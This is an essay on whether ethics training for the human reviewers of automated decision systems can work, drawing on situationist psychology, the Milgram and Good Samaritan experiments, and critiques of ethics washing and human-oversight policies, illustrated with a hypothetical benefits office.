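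Researchers could first run a much cheaper experiment with developers, which would also be closer to what the pilots did. They could give forty small teams a description of an unnamed AI system that later failed in several known ways. Half the teams would do the moral exercise and half would hold an ordinary risk meeting of the same length. Independent judges would then count how many of the real failures each team had predicted, and how many of those predictions appeared in its final recommendations. With forty teams, the experiment could detect only a fairly large difference. But if the ordinary meetings did just as well, the agency would have good reason to hesitate before paying for the larger trial.

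## Can character be relied on when situations shape what people do?

A reviewer at the benefits office may listen carefully in a moral exercise on Tuesday, then approve refusals on Wednesday without reading the files because the queue is long. Situationists would expect this, because they hold that circumstances explain conduct better than stable character traits do. If they are right, an employer who wants careful reviewers should spend its money on shortening the queue rather than on training the reviewers' characters.

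### The case against character

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris brought situationism from psychology into ethics in the late 1990s. They attacked the idea that most people have global traits, which show themselves reliably over time and across very different situations. A temperate person, for example, is moderate at home as well as in restaurants, and with drink as well as food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs their argument in two stages, which come to five steps:

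1. If most people had the traditional virtues as global traits, suitable experiments would show most people behaving virtuously across many kinds of situation.
2. The experiments don't show this. Small and morally trivial changes in a situation make a large difference to what people do.
3. So most people don't have the traditional virtues.
4. Aristotelian virtue ethics depends on many people having such traits.
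5. So Aristotelian virtue ethics is in serious trouble.

Harman once suggested that character may not exist. According to *A Response to Harman*, he thinks people keep believing in character traits because of confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, is more cautious. He accepts that people have "local" traits, which are stable only within a narrow range of situations, and that the same person can have both good and bad ones.

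The fourth step is the hardest to state precisely, and Doris later shifted to the more practical complaint that virtue ethics has little to offer people who lack the virtues. This is an objection to moral exercises only if training can't give people the virtues they lack. Most of the experiments can't show that, because the researchers didn't train the participants first.

In one of these experiments, people leaving a phone booth saw a woman drop a folder of papers. Of the 16 who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't. This result has had replication problems, although other studies also link mood to helping. In another experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

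Security camera footage is more encouraging about bystanders. In 219 recordings of public aggression from three countries, at least one bystander intervened in 91% of cases. But on average, fewer than four of the about 16 people present did so. That may be enough for a victim in a busy street, but it is less reassuring for a benefits claimant whose file only one person will ever see.

### Seminarians in a hurry

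*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes an experiment based on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past an injured man and an outsider stops to help him. Forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary prepared a short talk on either the parable or jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant then sent them one at a time to another building. He told some that they were late, some to go straight over, and others that they had a few minutes to spare.

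On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. The man worked for the researchers and rated each student's help from 0 (didn't notice that he might need any) to 5 (refused to leave him or insisted on taking him elsewhere). The student counts in the table are derived from the published percentages and averages.

| Hurry | Students who helped | Average help, parable talk | Average help, jobs talk |
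|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3.8 (5 students) | 1.7 (3 students) |
| Medium | 10 of 22 (45%) | 2.0 (10 students) | 1.7 (12 students) |
| High | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1.0 (4 students) | 0.5 (6 students) |

Only hurry had a statistically significant effect on whether students helped. Their type of religious belief didn't predict helping, and several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

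Darley and Batson's experiment provides very little evidence about whether thinking about the parable of the Good Samaritan made students more likely to help. Of the students who had prepared a talk on the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. But with about 20 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more. People often cite it as proof that thinking about ethics doesn't make anyone behave better, and Darley and Batson encourage this by writing that thinking about the parable did not increase helping.

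The result for hurry also depends on a few people. If two more of the ten late students had stopped, the figure for that group would have risen from 10% to 30%. Later research on time pressure is mixed. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* cites several studies suggesting that people help less when short of time. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children's helping* describes contradictory findings in adults, some of whom cooperated more in economic games when they had to decide quickly. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, people under high time pressure chose to help more often than people under less.

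One possible explanation is that people given a game or a questionnaire know they have a choice to make, while the seminarians had to realise it for themselves. Almost all the hurried students later mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but many apparently hadn't worked this out as they walked past. Others seemed anxious afterwards, and Darley and Batson think they felt torn between the man and the assistant who was waiting for them. Hurry may therefore affect attentiveness as well as willingness to act. Doris uses this point against philosophers who say that virtue is mainly a way of seeing, since what people see also seems to vary with the situation.

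### Milgram's shocks

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people they were taking part in a memory study. An experimenter instructed them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor, who protested and eventually fell silent. If participants hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, beginning with "Please continue."

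Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* notes that 26 of 40 people went all the way to 450 volts in the first experiment Milgram reported. When Milgram described the set-up to other people, they predicted that at most 1 or 2% would go that far, and none thought they would personally go beyond 300 volts.

Milgram's variations on his experiment give situationists even better evidence. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, report that the share of people who obeyed to the end ranged from 0 to 92.5%, with an average of about 43%. Participants' characters probably didn't differ that much between versions. In one variation, two experimenters gave contradictory orders, and everyone stopped either immediately or one step later.

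Milgram's basic result has held up well. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), a partial replication, Jerry Burger stopped soon after 150 volts for ethical reasons. That was the point at which the actor first demanded to be let out. Burger found 70% of people willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a similar study in Poland in 2015, 90% of participants complied fully. Grzyb and colleagues replicated Burger's study in 2025 and again found obedience close to Milgram's levels.

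What the participants thought they were doing is less clear. Dolan's *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience* (2016) describes a study of 117 of Milgram's audio recordings, which found that obedient participants had also tried to resist. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (2026) describes another analysis, which found that no obedient participant had followed the full procedure throughout. Some read out the next question while the actor was screaming and couldn't have heard it.

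The British Psychological Society reports that researchers who listened to 91 interviews, recorded just after Milgram's obedience experiment, found that most participants doubted anyone had come to serious harm. The researchers found little support for some psychologists' view that participants carried on because they believed in the study's scientific purpose. If most participants did doubt the harm, Milgram's results are weaker evidence about cruelty. They remain relevant to oversight because a reviewer who approves an AI system's wrong refusal doesn't usually believe she is harming anyone either.

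### Do the philosophers' replies help a training programme?

Milgram, like Darley and Batson, observed each participant on only one occasion. Such experiments can show that circumstances affect a group, but not whether the same person would behave consistently in different circumstances. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May did compare the same people across situations, and found that someone who was honest in one was not particularly likely to be honest in the next. *Errors about errors* (2002) accepts the situationists' data but argues that the experimental situations don't adequately test a character trait. Few psychologists now defend the strong situationism of the 1970s, and research on broad traits, such as conscientiousness, dominates the study of personality. Conscientiousness isn't the same as virtue, though, because a person can be conscientious in a bad cause.

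Philosophers have mostly replied that Harman and Doris misunderstand virtue. Rachana Kamtekar and Julia Annas argue that a virtue includes reasoning about what to do, so it is more than a habit of behaving in a certain way. Kamtekar adds that we should judge people's consistency by their own values and plans, so conduct that looks erratic to an observer may make sense to the person acting.

This is a reasonable account of virtue, and it suits moral exercises because they give people practice in reasoning. But reasoning can't help a hurried reviewer who doesn't notice there is anything to reason about. A reviewer who skips files every Friday to collect her daughter from school may also be consistent by her own standards, but that doesn't help the claimants whose files she skips.

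Christian Miller thinks most people have mixed traits, which operate across many situations but are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. A person might want to help others and also be very afraid of embarrassment. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think that fear of embarrassment explains much of what happened in experiments like the one with the screaming woman.

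Miller's view is the best defence of a modest training programme. A reviewer may already care about claimants but keep quiet because she doesn't want to look foolish for questioning a system that is usually right. The programme could give her practice in voicing doubts until speaking up embarrassed her less, without having to make her a better person in general. Her employer could then check whether she reported more doubts at work.

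Maria Merritt prefers an account of virtue based on David Hume to one based on Aristotle, and argues that people's social surroundings help to sustain their character. Alfano goes further and claims that virtue can't exist without social reinforcement. He says adults become more generous when people tell them they are generous. These views support training a whole team together and meeting regularly. They also imply that a reviewer could lose her good habits if she moves to a careless team. One colleague's good example may not prevent this, since Burger's participants obeyed about as often after watching someone refuse.

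The most common reply is that virtue is rare and philosophers have always said so. DePaul argues that the experimental results are roughly what Plato would have predicted. This may save virtue ethics as a theory, but it gives little reason to rely on virtue in an office. Suppose one reviewer in 20 is fully virtuous. If reviewers join teams at random, a team of twelve has a 54% chance of having no fully virtuous member (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), and an oversight system has to work in teams like that too.

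A defender of training can answer that people can improve without becoming fully virtuous. Doris discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Lawrence Blum, who thinks reflecting on moral exemplars can make people better even if they will never match them. That seems plausible, but it leaves open whether the improvement would last through a bad day at work, and existing studies of ethics training haven't tested this with overseers.

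### Sixty claims a day

At the benefits office, a reviewer faces several of the pressures from these experiments at once. The team leader wants sixty reviews a day, which leaves seven and a half minutes for each claim in a 450-minute working day. If it takes 15 minutes to check a claim properly and two minutes to approve the system's recommendation after a glance, a reviewer who meets the target can check only about 25 claims properly and has to approve the other 35 after a glance.

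If the system's errors are spread evenly, about 58% of them will be in files that she never opens, and she can't help those claimants however attentive she is. Practical wisdom would help her choose the 25 claims most likely to be wrong, but no virtue would give her time to check more. She could check 28 claims, or 70%, if her target were forty, and all of them if it were thirty.

The team leader can pressure people to skip files just by asking pleasantly how the queue is going. *Please continue*, by Kaposi, a psychologist who has studied the Milgram recordings, argues that participants quit once they thought the experimenter was rude but had little defence against his milder remarks. The target may also have risen from fifty to fifty-five and then to sixty. People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, which may be one reason Milgram's participants kept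 going.

The system is usually right, so the reviewer rarely learns that a hasty approval was a mistake. Her colleagues approve its decisions on claims just as quickly, much like the stranger who ignored the screams from the next room. A wrong refusal can therefore go through even if none of them is callous.

A moral exercise takes place in very different conditions. Nobody is waiting for the next claim, participants have several minutes to write down their thoughts, and the moderator has asked them to think about risks. The case is on a sheet of paper in front of them instead of hidden among sixty others. They don't have to realise for themselves that the situation calls for a decision, which the hurried seminarians found difficult.

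A reviewer who does well in the exercise has therefore shown, at most, that she is attentive in a quiet room. Doris would call this a local trait. He also cites research suggesting that people who are good at mathematics in the classroom may not be as good at similar calculations at work. An employer should be just as wary of assuming that moral attention will transfer to the job.

An important advantage of the quiet room is that people can plan there. Doris gives the example of a married person whose colleague, after a long flirtation, suggests dinner while the spouse is away. Declining the invitation is safer than relying on one's character at dinner. Reviewers could use an exercise to plan in the same way, for instance by agreeing not to start reviewing refusals in the last half-hour of a shift. But they can plan only what they control, which doesn't include the target.

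### Can fortitude resist the situation?

Hagendorff's list of AI virtues already takes account of some of this psychology. He uses the term "bounded ethicality", which Wilders and colleagues explain as the cognitive, emotional and situational limits that stop people from acting on their values. Among these limits he includes stress, financial incentives, peer pressure, bad decisions by managers and unconscious biases. He proposes his two second-order virtues, practical wisdom and fortitude, as the best defence against them.

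A situationist would say that this assumes what is in dispute, because fortitude is itself a disposition. If a deadline can stop a caring person from acting on her care, we need evidence that it can't also stop a brave person from acting on her courage. Hagendorff could add another virtue to protect fortitude, but the same question would arise about that one. The Milgram recordings suggest that the problem is real, because many people objected to the experimenter and then gave the next shock.

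The objection is weaker against practical wisdom, because a person can use it to plan around a situation instead of resisting it. A reviewer who knows that she gets careless after four o'clock can do the difficult claims in the morning. This requires accurate self-knowledge, and the predictions people gave Milgram about their own behavior show how wrong we can be about ourselves. The office's records of when she opens files would be a better guide than her own impression.

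Besides virtue, Hagendorff recommends less stress and pressure, better examples from leaders, discussion groups and more openness to outside criticism. These measures make his proposal much more realistic, but they make it harder to tell whether the virtues have any effect. If an office trains its reviewers and halves their workload in the same month, a fall in errors won't show that the training helped.

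### Practising close to the work

Situationism is less of a threat to oversight than to Aristotle's account of virtue. Aristotle wanted people to be courageous in every situation that calls for courage, but a benefits reviewer has to be reliable mainly in one job, with one system. Doris accepts that people can behave consistently over time in very similar situations. If so, an employer could try to develop a useful local trait, such as opening the file before approving a refusal, without assuming that the reviewer will also become more attentive as a parent or a friend.

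The practice would then have to resemble the job. Reviewers could work through realistic claims in their usual software, with a visible queue and a few wrong recommendations mixed in. Some sessions should be held late in the day. The first session could be slow enough for people to discuss what they notice, and later ones could get faster, since a calm exercise doesn't give people practice at noticing things under time pressure.

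A colleague could also play the team leader and politely ask for more speed. The reviewer would practise saying, "I'm not approving this until I've read the file," and then leave the claim unapproved. Milgram's obedient participants showed that objecting isn't enough. Later research by Burger and colleagues, which Uzelac and Yang summarise, found that a sense of personal responsibility was crucial to people's decisions to resist, while concern for the victim didn't necessarily lead them to disobey. The discussion afterwards should therefore cover who answers for a wrong refusal and how the claimant would feel.

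People will need to practise different things. At a summer camp for children, the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues found that each child had a characteristic pattern of reactions. One child might become aggressive when other children teased him, and another when an adult warned him. Similarly, one reviewer may stop opening files when the queue passes a hundred, and another when the team leader is standing nearby. Each could use the office's records to find her own pattern and rehearse a response to it.

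Reviewers would need to repeat the practice, especially after any change in their work. A local trait may not persist after a switch to new software or another team, because the reviewer is then in a different situation.

The office should change the situation as well. Milgram's participants stopped when two authorities disagreed, so it might help if a quality officer who doesn't report to the team leader had the authority to tell reviewers to slow down. The software could open the claimant's file automatically. Cutting the target from sixty to forty would probably do more than either, but the office would need 50% more reviewers to handle the same number of claims. If it can't afford them, it can at least decide which 25 claims each reviewer should check properly every day. Experienced reviewers could work that out together in an afternoon, and a moral exercise would be a good way to do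 it.

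## Does training virtue shift responsibility from institutions to individuals?

Suppose the benefits office keeps its target of sixty reviews a day and sends the reviewers to a moral exercise. It now expects more of them, but they have no more time or authority. If someone then loses their home because of a wrong refusal, the office can say that it trained its staff to be responsible.

Critics of AI ethics make three complaints that apply here. Ethics programmes may serve the employer more than the public. People with little control over a system may take the blame when it fails. Oversight policies may require things that people can't do, however good their character is. The last two complaints can apply even to an employer who is sincere about ethics.

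### Ethics washing

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, discusses "ethics washing", in which companies adopt the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would burden them. Green thinks the usual focus on individual engineers helps companies do this, because people discuss the engineers' choices instead of the business model. Engineers rarely have much power over corporate strategy. Executives can keep them from knowing the full purpose of their work, and those who protest often resign or are removed from the project while the company carries on.

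Google, for example, withdrew from a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage after employees objected, and then published ethical guidelines for AI. Several years later it was aggressively pursuing new defence contracts. Green also recounts the experience of Thomas Metzinger, one of only four ethicists on a 52-member European Commission expert group. Metzinger was assigned to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, but industry representatives had them removed, and the group's guidelines no longer ruled out any system. The guidelines instead made human oversight a key requirement, which gave overseers part of their job. The 2023 proposal for moral exercises cites those guidelines.

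According to Wilders and colleagues, Ben Wagner, who has written about ethics as an escape from regulation, wants common criteria for judging the quality of ethical commitments. Moral exercises would need such criteria too. Scantamburlo and colleagues side with critics who say that AI ethics has concentrated on procedures and design choices that have little power to reform anything. But they describe their own framework as "shifting the focus from external factors to those within the individual". This addresses the complaint about procedures but strengthens the objection that training virtue shifts responsibility from institutions to individuals.

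The company pilot had the same weakness, since its task took the AI assistant for granted. One participant wrote on the feedback form that it was hard to persuade clients and colleagues to adopt ethical ways of working, because these are "often at odds with the way we do business". Green would say this conflict was the subject most worth discussing.

Still, Green's examples don't show that ethics programmes caused the bad decisions, or that laws would have been stricter without them. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 despite years of corporate ethics statements. Green also considers moral philosophy essential to improving technology. He would judge an ethics programme by who defines it and what it changes in practice, which is a fair test for a moral exercise.

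### Who takes the blame?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure over which they had limited control, which protects the system's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made things worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and they relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and chose not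 to shut the reactor down to fix it.

In a more recent case, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Green recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that the system's suppliers immediately blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed them, saying that it "wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

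Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Training in virtue could strengthen the illusion. An employer that has taught its reviewers to feel responsible can blame a reviewer who misses an error, and the reviewer may well agree. In the dialogue at the Dutch bank, some data scientists felt responsible for outcomes despite being far from the final decisions. That feeling is useful in someone who can change the result, but it may only cause distress in someone who can't.

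None of this excuses people who had real control. A reasonable check is whether another competent and conscientious person with the same time, information and authority would probably have prevented the harm. That seems true in Detroit, since Green describes the match as clearly incorrect. It is much less certain at Three Mile Island. If another person would probably have failed too, disciplining the operator just leaves someone else in the same position.

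### Asking for what people can't do

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the policies requires an agency to test, before using an algorithm, whether people can oversee it.

The evidence he collected is discouraging. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in detention. In one study, making a model more transparent left people less able to detect its errors. Training reduced some aspects of automation bias but did not eliminate it.

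Green thinks the difficulty is built into the task. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves. More honest or courageous officials would face the same problem. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention this research and don't claim that their exercises solve the problem, so they disagree with Green less than one might expect. But an agency can't substitute an exercise for evidence that its oversight works.

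His conclusion is too pessimistic for some kinds of work. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His argument is about people who judge individual outputs as the algorithm produces them, so it doesn't count against training developers or the managers who decide whether to buy a system.

Another of his objections would apply even if oversight worked perfectly. Suppose the benefits office's policy was to refuse anyone who had ever missed a rent payment. Attentive reviewers would make sure the system refused exactly those people, and their care would make an unjust policy look more respectable.

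### What more virtue would have changed at the bank

The bank employee raised doubts about an account freeze with a manager, without success. The employee already had several of the virtues that an exercise is supposed to develop, but the system left no room for discretion or explanation.

A braver employee might have refused to enter the codes. The account would have stayed frozen, the caller would have reached the fraud department later or through a colleague, and the employee might have got into trouble. A wiser employee might have found kinder words, though the procedure still required them to say that the freeze was related to terrorism.

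Perhaps the employee shouldn't have had the power to release the account, either, because someone financing terrorism would also try to sound plausible on the phone. A better reform would be to let staff say only that the bank is reviewing some transactions, and to have a specialist look at disputed freezes within a day. Requests for these changes should go to whoever is responsible for the procedure.

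More virtue could have made a large difference there. An attentive writer of the procedure would have imagined an innocent customer hearing the word "terrorism" from someone who couldn't explain it. A responsible one would have checked how many frozen accounts belonged to innocent people. So the bank has more to gain from training the virtues of the people who write its procedures than from making its telephone staff braver.

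### Making institutions justify the system

Green wants to move the main burden from overseers to the agencies that use algorithms. Under his proposal, an agency must first write a report explaining why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be beyond a red line and no report could justify them. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

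| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely automated | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit | People decide alone |

If the plan involves human oversight, the agency must also show by experiment that people can provide it. Green suggests starting with members of the public, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would do the job. Next, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

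At the benefits office, this process would have forced someone to explain why a machine should close claims after 14 days without human review. People miss deadlines for many reasons, so closing a claim requires discretion. With luck, the agency would have found the problem of claimants in hospital before it had to depend on Nadia to mention them.

Johann Laux of the University of Oxford focuses on the overseers and assumes that some of them will lack the competence or the incentive to do the job well. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux applies this to AI in six principles: institutions should justify their oversight with evidence, rotate auditors, have groups make important decisions, limit each body's powers, let people appeal, and be open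 about how oversight works.

Some of these principles conflict. Rotating auditors makes them less dependent on the companies they audit, but also gives them less time to learn how a system works. Group decisions also need careful design. Laux points out that pooling two people's judgements almost never improves accuracy, so the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches would need a third person if its aim were accuracy.

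Laux also raises the possibility of holding overseers liable when they fail intentionally or through negligence. That could be fair to a doctor who has time to read the file, but for a reviewer with sixty claims a day it might give the moral crumple zone legal force, unless courts considered how much control the reviewer actually had.

Both proposals are mainly for public bodies, so the bank would not need anyone's approval under Green's scheme. Both also depend on the people who carry them out, because an agency can write a flattering report about a system it has already decided to buy, and a council can approve the report without reading it.

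### Time, information and the power to stop

An employer can improve the job without waiting for a new law. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience checked an AI system's marks for student tests. They had 20 minutes for two sets of 41 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most started by regrading everything, then realised they couldn't finish. Participants were unsure of their responsibilities, and some felt useless or bored. One found it hard to concentrate on overseeing the AI because "you don't have much information about the system".

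Participants did better when they could choose what to check. Some groups looked at answers with no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to make more mistakes. One participant looked for students who had failed because the AI was too strict, and had a more positive experience than others in the group. This is a modest example of practical wisdom, and it was possible only because the task let people set priorities.

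The paper combines these findings with research on work design, which studies how the organisation of a job affects the people doing it. It suggests designing interfaces that give overseers varied work, a clear role, some choice of method, contact with colleagues and manageable demands. For example, a grading tool could have a button for changing a mark but none for accepting it, so that people don't feel they have to approve every answer. It could also put borderline fails in a separate area. These are sensible ideas, but the workshops produced only paper prototypes and can't show that overseers would catch more errors. The researchers also set the time limit, so the study isn't evidence of how common time pressure is at work.

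The law does little to encourage this kind of redesign. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier could warn reviewers about automation bias while their employer kept the long queue that encourages it.

Overseers also need the authority to stop something, but that authority is dangerous without good information. At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode the automatic safety system at the wrong moment. The benefits office could therefore match each person's authority to what that person can see. Any reviewer could hold a refusal for two days without permission, because a reviewer who has read the file knows a good deal about that claim and a short delay does little harm. Suspending the whole system affects thousands of people, so that decision should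 go to a quality officer who sees the error figures from every team. If three reviewers ask for a suspension, the officer could be required to answer within a day.

A company that wants to hear about problems also has to protect the people who report them. Green describes Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Both were senior experts whose job was to raise such problems, and they did not lack fortitude.

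Wilders and colleagues recommend a "just culture", a safety management term for a workplace where people can report problems and honest mistakes without fear of punishment. In practice, Omar should be able to take his complaint about the sixty-a-day target to someone outside the team leader's chain of command. The office could also check a year later whether people who raised concerns had received worse appraisals than their colleagues, or had left. With only a few complaints a year, the figures wouldn't prove much, but managers might behave better if they knew someone would look at them.

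### What institutions still need from people

Defenders of virtue can correctly reply that powers are useless if nobody is willing to use them. A simple calculation, in which all the figures are assumed, shows how much this matters. Suppose the system makes 100 wrong refusals, and reviewers have time to open 40 of those files and recognise 20 of the errors. How many they correct then depends on how often they challenge a refusal they believe is wrong, and how often a challenge succeeds.

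| | 20% of challenges succeed | 80% of challenges succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers challenge half of the errors they recognise** | 2 corrected | 8 corrected |
| **Reviewers challenge 90% of them** | 3.6 corrected | 14.4 corrected |

If training makes reviewers more willing to object, it corrects 1.6 more errors in the unreformed office and 6.4 more in the reformed one, so reform makes the training four times as valuable. An office that has to choose should start with reform, because it corrects six more errors even if the reviewers stay as timid as before. If the reviewers also had time to open every file and still recognised half of the errors, the last figure in the table would rise from 14.4 to 36.

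The calculation treats reviewers' willingness to make a challenge as independent of the challenge's chance of success, which probably makes training look better than it is. Reviewers who see most of their challenges fail are likely to stop making them. What looks like a lack of courage may partly be an accurate view of the odds, so giving reviewers real authority might make them bolder without any training.

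Another reply is that even good rules need interpreting. A reviewer who may hold a refusal in case of "serious doubt" has to decide what counts as serious. But this discretion carries the same risk of unequal treatment as a doctor's. Green cites evidence that judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

One reply is that moral exercises can reveal faults in the institution. Participants in the first two pilots asked for committees to monitor the AI systems they discussed. Crafa and Scantamburlo also report that the company asked whether using OpenAI's technology would limit its control over ethical matters. None of these concerns is about anyone's character. An exercise can gather such concerns from departments that rarely talk to each other, while a manager reading separate complaints might not connect them.

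But a committee with no power to delay a release would be another form of ethics washing. Wilders and colleagues say that dialogue alone can't undo workplace power, bad incentives or a lack of resources, but can help people name these problems and lay a foundation for changing them. Whether anything changes depends on how the employer responds to the problems people name.

### When an exercise replaces reform

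An exercise becomes a substitute for reform when it is an employer's only response to a problem that the participants have no power to fix. Managers may do this in good faith, believing that an afternoon of reflection has made the system safer, especially if the participants enjoyed it.

Participants in the bank's dialogue thought that people accept orders on sensitive matters more easily if they have voiced an opinion and felt heard. A reading round is very good at making people feel heard, so it could leave staff more content to follow a harmful procedure. High satisfaction scores would then hide the problem.

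Several signs would suggest that this is happening:

- The same complaint about time or authority comes up in one session after another, and nobody with the power to act has answered it.
- Reviewers attend, but the people who set targets, buy systems and write procedures don't.
- When a regulator asks whether oversight works, the employer gives attendance figures instead of error rates.
- After a serious mistake, the employer retrains or disciplines the reviewer without looking at the workload or the information on the screen.
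- Nobody has ever held a case or stopped the system, even though audits keep finding errors.

The last sign means little without the audits, because a system that rarely fails gives people few reasons to stop it. Repeated complaints can also have an innocent explanation, such as a budget the office doesn't control. The manager should then tell the staff so and say which checks they can safely drop.

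The benefits office could guard against the problem by enforcing the deadline for managers' replies. If managers haven't answered the proposals from one exercise when the next is due, the office should cancel the next exercise and have the managers spend that afternoon writing their answers.
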